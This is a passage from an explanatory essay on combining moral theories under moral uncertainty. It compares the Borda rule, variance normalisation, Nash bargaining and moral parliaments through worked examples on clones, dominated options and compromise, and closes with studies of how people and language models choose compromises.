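Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the Borda rule is non-arbitrary only if real strengths of preference lie behind the rankings. A theory that only ranks options may include the claim that no such strengths exist. If an agent believes such a theory, a rule that assigns strengths anyway solves the problem only for a different agent, who believes what Tarsney calls a "cardinal surrogate" of the theory. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, also allows that moral theories may be intrinsically ordinal.

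The dispute affects how we judge the Borda rule's violation of independence. Maskin defends the violation because the position of Z in a voter's ranking can be evidence about the gap in utility between X and Y. Suppose a voter's utilities for the three options come from an unknown distribution that treats the options alike. Maskin proves that the expected gap between X and Y is larger if Z falls between them than if it doesn't. He therefore weakens Arrow's independence condition so that the overall order of X and Y can also depend on how many options each voter places between them. Only the Borda rule satisfies this weaker condition together with several others that almost all voting rules satisfy.

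This is a good argument for the rule when strengths of preference exist but are unknown, as may be the case for real voters or for a wildlife bureau that has submitted only a ranking. But the proof assumes that utilities exist. If Kant's ethics has none, the number of acts ranked between lying and murder is not evidence of how much worse one is than the other.

The Borda rule might still be a reasonable procedure even if its scores don't estimate how choiceworthy options are. MacAskill and colleagues deny that the scores represent choiceworthiness according to an ordinal theory. Tarsney grants that it is hard to prove the rule arbitrary, since it treats every step in a ranking equally and has attractive formal properties. For instance, it never selects an option that loses to every other in pairwise votes.

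Tarsney also objects that splitting an option changes Borda scores, as it does variances. MacAskill and colleagues again solve this by giving each option a share of the space of possibilities, but Tarsney doubts that anyone can assign such shares in a principled way without absurd results. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (2018), Nehring also criticises the Borda rule for being sensitive to near-duplicates and inferior options, and proposes weighting pairwise comparisons unequally, with weights that depend on the rankings.

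Tarsney's alternative for ordinal theories is a Condorcet method called the McKelvey uncovered set. When there are no pairwise ties, one option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The agent may choose any uncovered option. In Julia's case only the retrial remains, because it beats both alternatives. In Jane's case the set is A, B and D before the update, and A, C and D afterwards. The theory that gained credence ranks C above B, so the change is an improvement according to that theory, unlike the change under the Simpson–Kramer method. The drawback is that the rule often leaves several options, and in Jason's case it leaves all three applicants.

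### When only some goals have strengths

An agent may have credence in both utilitarianism, which measures how strongly one option should be preferred to another, and Kant's ethics, which doesn't. Tarsney describes three ways to combine such theories: ignore the strengths of preference, assign strengths to the theories that lack them, or combine similar theories first.

Ignoring how strongly theories favour their options treats all theories alike but can discard important information. In one of Tarsney's examples, Alice has 49% credence in hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and 49% in a theory that also values beauty. Both theories measure pleasure in the same units. Hedonism favours one option by 1 unit, and the other theory favours the alternative by 100. Alice's remaining 2% is in a theory that only ranks options and agrees with hedonism. If she counts only rankings, hedonism's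 choice wins by 51% to 49%, although the strengths of the two theories that hold 98% of her credence together clearly favour the alternative.

Ignoring strengths of preference can also produce a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the Borda rule and variance normalisation have a similar problem.

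MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively favour converting each ranking into Borda scores, scaling those scores to have the same variance as the utilities of other theories, and taking a weighted sum. If the wildlife goal only ranks the forest options, it gives the full reserve a score of 2, mixed use 1 and logging everything 0. These scores have a standard deviation of about 0.82, while the timber utilities have one of about 0.41. After scaling, the weighted totals are 1.47 for logging everything, 1.15 for mixed use and 0.98 for the full reserve, so the planner logs everything.

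The conversion puts mixed use exactly halfway between the worst and best options for wildlife, but the ranking is compatible with any position between them. If the wildlife goal did have strengths of preference, and they put mixed use 95% of the way from worst to best, mixed use would win narrowly, by 1.49 to 1.47. Equal spacing is therefore an extra assumption that can determine which option wins.

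Scaling the scores creates a further problem when theories rank some options as tied. Tarsney imagines a million options and ten theories that only rank them, all agreeing that the same hundred options are better than the rest. Nine theories rank each of the rest separately, while the tenth treats them all as equal. These ties reduce the variance of the tenth theory's scores, so normalisation magnifies its preferences among the top hundred by a factor of about 58 relative to the others. If its credence is 1% and the other nine share the remaining credence equally, it outweighs any five of them combined. Its extra influence comes from a disagreement about options that nobody would choose. Tarsney considers this a serious objection if the scale covers only the current decision, but arguably not if it covers every possible option.

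Tarsney prefers to combine theories in stages. Theories that suit the same method are combined first, and the results then go into a final vote that uses only the information common to all theories. In his example, Carl is driving a truck that an unknown person has sabotaged, and it is about to kill five people. Betty can save them only by destroying the truck, which would kill Carl and ruin the priceless art he is carrying. She has credence in four theories:

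| Theory | Credence | Destroy the truck | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 30% | −30 | −100 |
| Pleasure and beauty | 30% | −230 | −100 |
| Duty-based, allows killing Carl | 25% | Permissible | Wrong |
| Duty-based, forbids killing Carl | 15% | Wrong | Permissible |

Under My Favourite Option, Betty should destroy the truck, since theories with 55% of her credence favour it. Under Tarsney's method, she first takes a weighted sum of the scores from the two theories with strengths. Destroying the truck scores −78 and doing nothing scores −60, so the two theories' combined credence of 60% counts in favour of doing nothing, which then wins the final vote by 75% to 25%. The method uses strengths where they exist without requiring made-up ones for the duty-based theories, but the size of the difference between −78 and −60 does not affect the final vote.

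MacAskill and colleagues considered a procedure of this kind and rejected it because it violates Updating Consistency. Suppose an ordinal theory with credence 4/9 ranks A first, B second and C third. Two other theories, whose strengths of preference can be compared, have credences of 2/9 and 3/9. The first gives A, B and C values of 20, 10 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 10 and 20. Together these two theories favour C, and their combined credence of 5/9 wins them the final vote. If the agent then abandons the theory with credence 2/9, the ordinal theory's share rises to 4/7 and A wins, so A benefits from a loss of credence in a theory that ranked it first.

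Tarsney replies that MacAskill's own method has the same defect. When several theories share a unit, the method must scale them as a group to preserve the known comparisons between them. Consider three theories that all have strengths:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 30% | 1 | 0 | −1,000,000,000 |
| S | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

R and S share a unit, but T is not comparable with either. The huge negative number for C inflates the variance of R and S as a group, so scaling leaves them with almost no influence over the choice between A and B, and B wins. If the agent abandons R and raises its other credences in proportion, A wins, even though R ranked A first.

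Tarsney concludes that probably no plausible rule for such varied theories can satisfy Updating Consistency, and he tentatively defends combining them in stages as the least bad approach. His conclusion also weakens the case for preferring the Borda rule to Condorcet methods, because that case relies heavily on Updating Consistency. The Borda rule does satisfy the condition when every theory is merely ordinal, but an agent with more varied theories has less reason to reject a rule just because it violates the condition.

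## Can adding or removing options change the verdict?

Borda scores and narrow normalisation both depend on the whole option set, so adding or removing an option that the agent would never choose can change the verdict.

### Two conditions with one name

Arrow's and Nash's conditions are both called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but they are different. Arrow's condition is about what happens when rankings change and the options stay the same. If mixed use moves up or down in the wildlife goal's ranking, but no goal's ranking of logging against the reserve changes, the overall order of those two must stay the same. Nash's condition, which social choice theorists call contraction consistency, applies when options are removed and preferences stay the same. If the option originally chosen is still available, it must still be chosen.

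Arrow may have confused the two. He defended his condition with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after the polls close, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters ranked the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* points out that this example changes the list of available candidates, but nobody's preferences need to change.

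A rule can satisfy Arrow's condition but violate contraction consistency, or vice versa. Pairwise majority satisfies Arrow's condition because it compares two options without looking at any others. But in the case of Jason, the manager whose three applicants form a cycle, every applicant loses to one of the others. Whoever Jason hires, removing the third applicant leaves a pair in which the other applicant wins, so pairwise majority violates contraction consistency. An agent that calculates Borda scores once over all conceivable options and never revises them satisfies contraction consistency but not Arrow's condition.

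Under the ordinary Borda rule, Jason hires Carl. If Anna withdraws, he hires Ben, because theories with 60% of his credence rank Ben above Carl. MacAskill defends this reversal by treating the theories as parties with competing claims. On his view, the majority preference for Ben over Carl is an objection to hiring Carl, but while Anna is available, the same kind of objection applies to Ben, since an even larger majority prefers Anna to him. Once she withdraws, only the objection to Carl remains. This defence is reasonable when the missing option had real support, but it does not help with options that have none.

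### Copies

Suppose someone proposes a second mixed-use plan for the forest that is slightly worse than the first for both timber and wildlife. The Borda scores become:

| Option | Timber points (weight 0.6) | Wildlife points (weight 0.4) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log everything | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Mixed use | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Worse copy of mixed use | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Full reserve | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

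Without the copy, logging everything beat mixed use by 1.2 to 1.0. Adding the copy gives mixed use one more point, because both goals rank the copy below the original. Logging gains only 0.6, because only the timber goal ranks the copy below logging, so mixed use now wins by 2.0 to 1.8.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that this works in general. If at least one voter prefers an option to its rival, adding enough slightly worse copies of that option will move it ahead of the rival, however far behind it started. In the forest vote, adding two worse copies of the full reserve would make the reserve win by 2.8 to 2.4. If the wildlife goal had a weight of only 1%, the reserve would need 197 copies to win.

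Maskin's defence of the Borda rule does not apply here. It treats the options ranked between two others as evidence of how strongly one is preferred to the other, and a copy that someone inserts on purpose provides no such evidence.

Copies have the opposite effect under rules that count only first choices. Suppose the timber goal consists of a hardwood goal and a softwood goal, each with weight 0.3, and there are two logging plans instead of one. If a different plan ranks first under each timber goal, the logging vote splits 0.3 to 0.3, and the reserve wins with 0.4. This can happen under My Favourite Option and in a moral parliament whose delegates do not know that the option with the most votes will win.

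### Sharing one weight among copies

MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example in which a bystander can do nothing while a train kills five people, flick a switch so that the train kills one, or push a large man in front of it. Given the bystander's credences, the Borda rule selects flicking the switch. If the bystander can flick the switch left or right with the same result, and counts these as two options, the rule selects doing nothing.

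Their solution is again a measure, which gives each option a share of the space of possibilities. An option's Borda score is the total share of the options ranked below it minus the total share of those ranked above it. If the three original options have a third each, flicking the switch left and flicking it right get a sixth each. The scores are the same as before, so the bystander flicks the switch.

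This works for exact copies, but not always for slightly worse ones. In the forest example, suppose mixed use and its worse copy each have a share of 1/6, while logging and the reserve each have 1/3. Logging scores 0.6 × 2/3 − 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.13. Mixed use scores 1/6 ≈ 0.17 and still wins, because it ranks above its copy on both goals. The planner would log everything only if the copy had less than 40% of the two plans' combined share.

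Still, the measure limits the effect of adding copies. If the three original options have equal shares, adding copies can make the reserve beat logging only if the wildlife goal has a weight above 37.5%.

The agent also needs to know how large each option is. MacAskill's thesis lists several measures, including a uniform measure over the positions and velocities of all particles, and the probabilities the agent would assign without any evidence. He leaves the choice open and relies on an intuitive sense of size. For example, picking up a cup covers more possibilities than picking up a whisky-filled cup at 2 a.m. on a particular date. Intuition is less helpful with two forest plans that differ in the route of one road, because it doesn't show whether the second plan is half of "mixed use" or a tiny part of it. The verdict can depend on which it is.

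Voting theorists call copies of an option clones. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (2009) defines a group of options as clones if every option outside the group stands in the same relation to all of them. For rankings, this means that nobody ranks an outside option between them. A method is clone-consistent if merging the clones into one option has no other effect on the result.

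But by this definition, mixed use and the full reserve are clones in the original forest example, because logging ranks above both for the timber goal and below both for the wildlife goal. Mixed use and logging are clones for the same reason. If the planner merges mixed use and the reserve, logging beats the merged option by 60 to 40, so any clone-consistent method that decides between two options by weight must log everything. Rankings alone do not show whether an option is a trivial variant or a real compromise, so a method that ignores all clones also ignores the compromise.

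Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman and Thomas Zavist devised in the 1980s, is clone-consistent, but it is a Condorcet method and so violates Updating Consistency. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes maximal lotteries as the first method shown to satisfy both clone independence and independence of irrelevant alternatives. This method chooses a lottery that no other option beats on average in pairwise votes. Under maximal lotteries, Jason would hire Anna with a probability of 20% and Ben or Carl with 40% each, and the forest planner would log everything.

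Another approach treats similarity as a matter of degree. Developers often train language models on human preferences by fitting scores to people's comparisons of possible answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that near-copies among the answers can distort the standard method, and proposes giving less weight to answers that resemble others. In an experiment where language models judged the answers, near-copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the reweighted ones.

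### Options that are worse for everyone

An option is Pareto-dominated if another available option is a Pareto improvement on it. Suppose someone proposes a forest plan with a timber utility of −10 and a wildlife utility of 0.2. Mixed use is better for both goals, so the new plan is not a serious candidate.

Under narrow variance normalisation, adding the plan still changes the result. The standard deviation rises from about 0.41 to 4.55 for the timber utilities and falls from 0.41 to 0.37 for the wildlife utilities. After rescaling, logging everything has a weighted total of 0.13, mixed use 0.54 and the full reserve 1.07, so the planner switches from logging to the reserve. Narrow range normalisation causes the same switch because the range of the timber utilities grows from 1 to 11.

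Under the Nash rule, the effect of adding the bad plan depends on the disagreement point. If that point stays at (0, 0), a planner who can use lotteries still chooses the 60:40 gamble between logging and the reserve, even with the bad plan available. But if the disagreement point is set at each goal's worst available utility, the bad plan moves it to (−10, 0). Timber then gains at least 10 from either logging or the reserve, so one more unit for timber raises the product of the two gains by only a small percentage, and the planner chooses the reserve with certainty.

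A Nash agent therefore satisfies contraction consistency only if its disagreement point stays the same when the option set changes. Even then, the condition may be too strong for an agent that can't use lotteries. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) notes that many researchers find Nash's condition implausible in bargaining problems without lotteries.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with Abdullah, who administers grants. He divides his credence between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

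| Proposal | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat research is Pareto-dominated, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should decide as if he had never received it. If he has equal credence in the two theories, narrow variance normalisation selects the disease project when the rat research is not an option. Adding the rat research shrinks the all-species scale to about a seventh of its former size, and cash transfers then win narrowly.

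The Nash rule makes the same switch if the disagreement point is the worst available utility for each theory. Without the rat research, that point is (10, 0). The rule picks the disease project, whose gains of 5 and 9 have a product of 45, because cash transfers and leaflets each leave one theory with no gain. Adding the rat research moves the point to (−50, 0). The rule then picks cash transfers, with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, over the disease project, with 65 × 9 = 585.

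To fix this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring dominated options when setting the scale or the disagreement point. An agent that uses a weighted sum would measure each theory's spread only over the Pareto frontier, and a Nash agent would take the worst utilities from that frontier. Abdullah then funds the disease project whether or not he receives the rat proposal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the two approaches are about equally good in this respect.

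Even with the repair, adding or removing a losing option can change the verdict if that option is not dominated. If the vegan group withdraws its application, only cash transfers and the disease project remain on the frontier, and the worst utilities on it are 10 and 9. With two options and equal credences, Abdullah should toss a coin between them under the Nash rule, although the leaflets would not have won if they had stayed.

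The filter is also easy to evade. Suppose the wildlife bureau changes the bad forest plan to raise its wildlife utility from 0.2 to 1.01. The plan is still terrible for timber, but it is now slightly better for wildlife than the full reserve, so no other option dominates it. It passes the filter and shrinks the timber scale, and the planner again chooses the reserve. A Nash agent also switches to the reserve, whether its disagreement point is the worst utilities on the frontier or the random dictator.

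Broad normalisation is a stronger defence. If the agent sets its scales by considering every decision it might face, adding a plan to today's list does not change them. The other options keep the same weighted totals, so the new plan can affect the choice only by winning. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the scales may still depend on dominated options in the set of all possible options, which also seems undesirable, but nobody can exploit this by submitting another proposal. Broad scales are still hard to work out, however.

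### Who writes the list

If the timber and wildlife bureaus can submit plans for the agent to consider, each gains by inventing ones that nobody will choose. Under the Borda rule, the wildlife bureau would submit worse copies of the reserve, and the timber bureau would respond with worse copies of its logging plan. Each wildlife copy raises the reserve's score relative to logging's by 0.4 points, and each timber copy raises logging's relative score by 0.6. If both submit the same number of copies, logging wins, as it did before any were added.

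Unlike tactical voting, manipulating the option set requires no misreporting. The decoy plans change the result even when both bureaus rate them honestly. So a rule under which components gain nothing by misreporting their utilities may still let them gain by inventing options.

Someone has to list the options before a person's moral theories can be combined by voting. A person who already leans towards one answer may keep adding variants until the rule selects it. An adviser who prepares the list can do the same without knowing much about the person's theories. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), cloning can give an option a chance of winning under the Borda rule exactly when the option is not Pareto-dominated. An outsider who controls the list could therefore promote almost any serious option.

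A ban on copies would not be enough, because an outsider can also add options that aren't copies. *New Candidates Welcome!* (2011) explains that clones have to stay next to each other in every ranking, while a new candidate can appear anywhere. Removing an option can also change the verdict, as when Anna's withdrawal gets Ben the job.

Since 2001, economists have studied a similar problem in elections, called strategic candidacy, in which candidates care who wins and decide whether to run. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) uses this model to analyse cloning, and describes later versions in which running has a small cost. An organisation could similarly charge its bureaus for each proposal, though this would also discourage useful ones. It could instead remove the reward for decoys by fixing the scales (for the weighted sum) or the disagreement point (for the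 Nash rule) before anyone submits a plan.

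## When do these rules choose a compromise?

Even when nobody tampers with the option set, whether the forest planner compromises depends on how good the compromise is. Suppose mixed use has utility x for both goals instead of 0.45. Logging everything still has utilities (1, 0), the full reserve still has (0, 1), and the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4.

The weighted sum gives mixed use a score of 0.6x + 0.4x = x and logging a score of 0.6. The planner therefore switches from logging to mixed use when x passes 0.6.

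Under the Nash rule with a disagreement point of (0, 0), a planner who can't use lotteries chooses mixed use for any positive x, because the other two options have a product of zero. This is true even when x is 0.05 and mixed use gives both goals almost no utility. A planner who can use lotteries keeps the 60:40 gamble between logging and the reserve until x reaches 0.5. Above that, it gambles between mixed use and logging. If q is the probability of mixed use, timber's expected utility is 1 − q(1 − x) and wildlife's is qx, and the weighted product is largest at q = 0.4/(1 − x). This is 80% when x is just above 0.5, 89% at 0.55 and 100% at 0.6. Throughout this range, the whole benefit of a better compromise goes to wildlife, whose expected utility rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while timber's stays at 0.6.

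In Newberry and Ord's parliament, the timber delegates don't accept a deal in which everyone votes for mixed use until 0.6, but deals between pairs of delegates become worthwhile just above 0.5.

| Rule | x below 0.5 | x from 0.5 to 0.6 | x above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Log everything | Log everything | Mixed use |
| Nash, no lotteries | Mixed use | Mixed use | Mixed use |
| Nash, with lotteries | Gamble: logging or reserve | Gamble: mixed use or logging | Mixed use |
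| Parliament, one deal for everyone | Log everything | Log everything | Mixed use |
| Parliament, deals between pairs | Log everything | Mixed use | Mixed use |
| Borda | Log everything | Log everything | Log everything |

The weighted sum and the Nash rule with lotteries fully adopt mixed use at the same value of x, but only because both goals' utilities run from 0 to 1. If we multiply the wildlife utilities by ten, the weighted sum selects the full reserve until x reaches about 0.87, while the Nash thresholds stay the same.

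### Straight and curved indifference lines

We can plot each option as a point, with its timber utility on the horizontal axis and its wildlife utility on the vertical axis. An indifference line connects points that a rule treats as equally good. For the weighted sum, these lines are straight, and their slope depends on the weights and the exchange rate between the two scales. Newberry and Ord describe finding the winner by starting with a line of that slope beyond all the options and sliding it towards the bottom left until it touches one.

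The line usually touches an extreme option first. Logging and the reserve lie on a second straight line, where the two utilities add up to 1. If x is below 0.5, mixed use lies below this second line and can't win under any combination of weights and exchange rate. If x is above 0.5, mixed use can win only if timber's share of the total influence, after applying the exchange rate, is between 1 − x and x. When x is 0.55, that range is 45% to 55%.

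Newberry and Ord criticize the weighted sum for being poor at selecting compromises. They imagine two options, each excellent on one moral theory and barely conscionable on the other. Their intuition is that neither should be chosen, and that an option both theories find at least somewhat choiceworthy would be better. They think a moral parliament can find such an option.

With two theories, their preferred parliament can't choose a compromise that lies below the line between the two extremes. The delegates' expected utilities without a deal are a point on that line, so any deal that benefits both sides must lie above it. This is why the forest delegates could not agree on mixed use at 0.45.

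The intuition may also come from imagining the wrong utilities. If a full reserve would be barely tolerable for timber, then mixed use should be better for timber than a coin toss between logging and the reserve. The planner measures utilities with such gambles, so mixed use would have a timber utility above 0.5. If the same is true for wildlife, mixed use is above the line.

The Nash product has curved indifference lines. With equal weights and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the (timber, wildlife) points (1, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 1) are all on one curve, because the two utilities multiply to 0.25 at each. At (0.25, 1), about 0.013 of extra timber utility makes up for a wildlife loss of 0.05. At (1, 0.25), making up for the same loss takes 0.25. A loss takes more to offset when the component that loses has little utility, so the option with the highest product is often one in the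 middle.

Lotteries limit this effect. They make available every point on the line between logging and the reserve, so a Nash planner who can use them never chooses an option below that line.

### Splitting a donation

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss James, who has a fixed charity budget that he can divide however he likes between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. He has some credence in a theory on which animal suffering counts for little, so fighting poverty is by far the better cause, and some in a theory on which improving animal welfare is by far the better cause. They report that many people in James's position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money.

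Suppose James has 60% credence in the first theory and that each theory's utility is linear in money, so every pound given to a cause does the same amount of good. On a graph, the possible divisions then lie on a straight line. The weighted sum gives the whole budget to one cause, unless the causes tie, in which case every division is equally good. The Nash rule, with the disagreement point at each theory's worst available utility, gives 60% to poverty and 40% to animals.

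Nash bargaining rates James's split no higher than a weighted coin flip, which weakens its apparent advantage. A coin with a 60% chance of giving everything to poverty and a 40% chance of giving everything to animals has the same expected utility on each theory as the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy to flip the coin. If these people do prefer dividing, the Nash rule recommends the division they like but doesn't capture their reason for liking it.

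A defender of the coin could reply that if thousands of donors each flipped one, their combined donations would almost certainly split close to 60:40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that this raises the separate problem of coordination among many people. They would first settle what a single uncertain agent should do.

### Risk about which theory is right

The coin and the split tie because the Nash rule is risk-averse about which theory is right but risk-neutral about ordinary uncertainty, such as how a coin will land. The rule in effect adds up logarithms, which rise more and more slowly, so it ranks options lower when they are much better on one theory than on the other. But it averages over ordinary uncertainty before taking the logarithm, so it doesn't penalize the coin for being random.

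Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two equally likely theories, two equally likely states of the world and a common scale. The first act gives the theories utilities of 2 and 1 in one state, and 1 and 2 in the other. The second act gives them 2 and 1 in both states. The weighted sum of expected utilities is 1.5 for both acts. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash rule ranks the first act higher, because its expected utility is 1.5 on each theory, which makes its weighted product 1.5, compared with √2 ≈ 1.41 for the second. But in either state, both acts give one theory 2 and the other 1. The rule equalises only expected utilities, so it won't satisfy anyone who wants the actual outcome to be balanced.

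The same feature explains why the Nash rule violates Independence. Suppose two options have utilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the weights are equal and the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). Each option has a weighted product of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the rule ranks them equally. Under Independence, a coin toss between them should be exactly as good as the first option for certain, since it only replaces a 50% chance of that option with a 50% chance of an equally good one. But the coin toss has expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5) and a weighted product of 0.5, so the rule ranks it higher. The weighted sum is 0.5 for both options and for the coin toss, so it ranks all three equally.

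Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the particular attitude to risk here dubious at best. They don't object to the violation of Independence in itself, since any rule that genuinely differs from the weighted sum must break some axiom of expected utility theory. Whether breaking Independence harms an agent is a separate question.

### Diminishing returns

A weighted sum can also be highest when a donation is divided, if each extra pound does less good than the one before. Suppose the good done by each cause is proportional to the square root of the donation, so that four times as much money does twice as much good. With 60% credence in the poverty theory, and equal utilities for giving everything to each theory's preferred cause, James should then give about 69% to poverty and the rest to animals. A 60:40 split also scores higher than the coin, at 0.6 × √0.6 + 0.4 × √0.4 ≈ 0.72 compared with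 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The Nash rule also ranks the split above the coin when returns diminish. So the two rules differ most when returns are constant, where the Nash rule ranks the split and the coin equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the weighted sum handles the case better. In their view, either returns do diminish when people want to divide their money, or dividing it isn't really better than giving it all to one cause.

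Diminishing returns explain the appeal of splitting donations better for large donors than for small ones. A large foundation may run out of good projects in one cause, but an ordinary donor's last pound does about as much good as the first. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that returns are arguably constant in some cases where people still feel a strong pull to split. Diminishing returns also rarely support a split that exactly matches the credences. In the example, they would do so only if each doubling of a donation added the same amount of good.

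### Proportional shares and Jackson cases

Kaczmarek and colleagues accept the wish to divide donations and start from a principle they call Proportionality, under which someone with a given credence in a theory should use that share of their resources as the theory recommends. In their example, a donor named Jane is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They point out that a split is attractive here because neither cause helps or hinders the other, and because under both theories this decision can be important compared with the others Jane will face.

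The principle gives no guidance when the options can't be divided. In the trolley case, for example, dangling the man's legs over the track instead of pushing him would save one of the two strangers, and the man would survive. But it would still violate his right completely, so it would not be half a rights violation.

Proportionality also fails in Jackson cases, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, who developed such examples in 1991. In these cases an agent should choose an option that it knows is not the best, because every other option is reckless. In the standard example, 100 miners are together in one of two equally likely shafts, and the mine is about to flood. Blocking the right shaft saves all of them, blocking the wrong one drowns all of them, and blocking neither kills ten. The sensible choice is to block neither, although blocking one of the shafts would certainly save everyone.

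When the uncertainty is purely moral, Proportionality never puts resources into an option that every theory considers second-best. In the earlier mine case, with giraffes in one shaft and canaries in the other, Singer's view recommends protecting the canaries and Kagan's recommends protecting the giraffes. Taken literally, the principle requires the agent to divide the bricks between the shafts. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that if both shafts are only partly blocked, debris will fill them and kill every animal, which is the worst outcome on both views.

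The first approach is to let each theory take account of what the other would do. This rules out dividing the bricks but doesn't help when one theory favours fertility treatment and the other favours contraception. Each theory does better by funding its own cause whatever the other does, and together they waste the money. Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, in which each party does the best it can and all end up worse off.

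The proposed solution is the market described earlier, where agents representing the theories can sign binding contracts to fund malaria nets or leave both shafts open.

The weighted sum can also handle Jackson cases. With equal credences, it leaves both shafts open, because that option averages 13.5 across the two views, while protecting the canaries averages 12.5 and protecting the giraffes averages 10. So these cases show that proportional division needs repair, but not that bargaining is better than the weighted sum.

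The two approaches still give different results for Jane and her two charities. If returns are constant, the weighted sum normally gives everything to one charity, as it does with James's budget.

Kaczmarek and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that we should treat moral uncertainty like a casino gamble. First, moral theories may not share a common unit, as casino winnings do. Second, they find it more attractive to look for the best compromise between theories than for the best bet on which is true. Third, treating moral uncertainty as a gamble conflicts with Proportionality. The last two reasons will persuade only someone who already shares their intuition.

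Their market avoids the problem of the weighted coin. With constant returns, neither theory gains by trading its share of the money for a chance at all of it, so Jane divides her donation. But she does so only because the model starts from proportional ownership, not because the theories prefer the split to the coin.

### What people choose

Philosophers have mostly argued about compromise from their own intuitions. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares the two rules with the judgements of a larger number of people. Participants imagined a local health department considering three proposals that affected three equally large groups. A proposal might shorten waiting times or journeys to appointments, add years of life, or cut the cost of a visit. Participants chose the proposal they considered the "best compromise".

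In the main set of scenarios, each group's benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. The researchers generated 19,657 such scenarios and found 162 where the sum and the Nash product had different winners. They tested 18 of these, along with others where the rules agreed.

The participants were adults in the United States, recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk. They had to pass a test on reading charts, which 646 of 3,239 people did. One group saw an area chart, in which the proposal with the largest total area has the largest sum. A second group saw a three-dimensional chart, in which the proposal with the largest volume has the largest product. A third group saw both charts, and a fourth saw neither. Each group had 102 participants, who judged four scenarios each. Random guessing would pick any given proposal a third of the time.

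| Chart shown | Rules disagree: chose the Nash option | Rules disagree: chose the sum's option | Rules agree: chose the shared option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

People favoured the Nash option in every condition, and most strongly when they saw only the chart designed to represent the sum. Moore and colleagues found the same tendency in scenarios with benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101.

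The main set tests fewer distinct situations than the number of scenarios suggests. With three equal groups and only these three values, the two rules can have different outright winners in just one kind of case, where one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, and another gives every group 51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, and the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. People who simply like equal outcomes would also choose the second.

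Moore and colleagues therefore compared the Nash product separately with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality and with a rule that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group. When either rule led to a different choice from the Nash product, participants preferred the Nash option, so a simple taste for equality is less likely to be the full explanation. But asking for the "best compromise" may have steered people away from the proposal with the largest total. The study also offered no lotteries, so it doesn't show whether people would accept James's coin, and it concerned groups of people rather than one person's moral theories.

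The choice between the rules may not matter often. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of values that bear on everyday dilemmas, and the rules gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases. In data from the Moral Machine project, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save, the results differed in 89 of 12,600 cases. These rates depend heavily on how one turns the data into utilities.

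### What language models choose

Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models from 2023 and early 2024, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. Without any description, GPT-4 chose the Nash option in 63 of 72 responses where the rules disagreed, and Claude 3 Opus chose it in 67 of 72. Neither model ever chose the sum's option. An older model, davinci-002, performed at about chance.

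When the rules agreed, however, GPT-4 chose the shared option in only 16 of 40 responses and Claude 3 Opus in 18 of 40. A model that multiplied utilities would have done well in both kinds of case. The models may instead have picked the proposal that gave every group the same benefit, which was always available when the rules disagreed.

Later studies use different tasks, and their results are less consistent. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro divided goods among people who valued them differently. The models rarely proposed the most equal division, which people often prefer, and tended to maximise total welfare unless they were instructed to be fair. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet selected the fairest division from a list, they consistently chose equal ones. Moore and colleagues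 also used lists, so their results may not predict what a model would propose on its own.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, assign a series of tasks to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. Each allocator's score was a measure of equality multiplied by a measure of efficiency, so it could not score well by ignoring either one. The paper concludes that most models lean utilitarian, favouring productivity at the cost of severe inequality. But 15 of the 20 scored lower than random assignment. Always using the most efficient recipients reached an efficiency of 122, while no model exceeded 70. The models spread tasks unequally without gaining much efficiency, which suggests poor allocation at least as much as a utilitarian preference.

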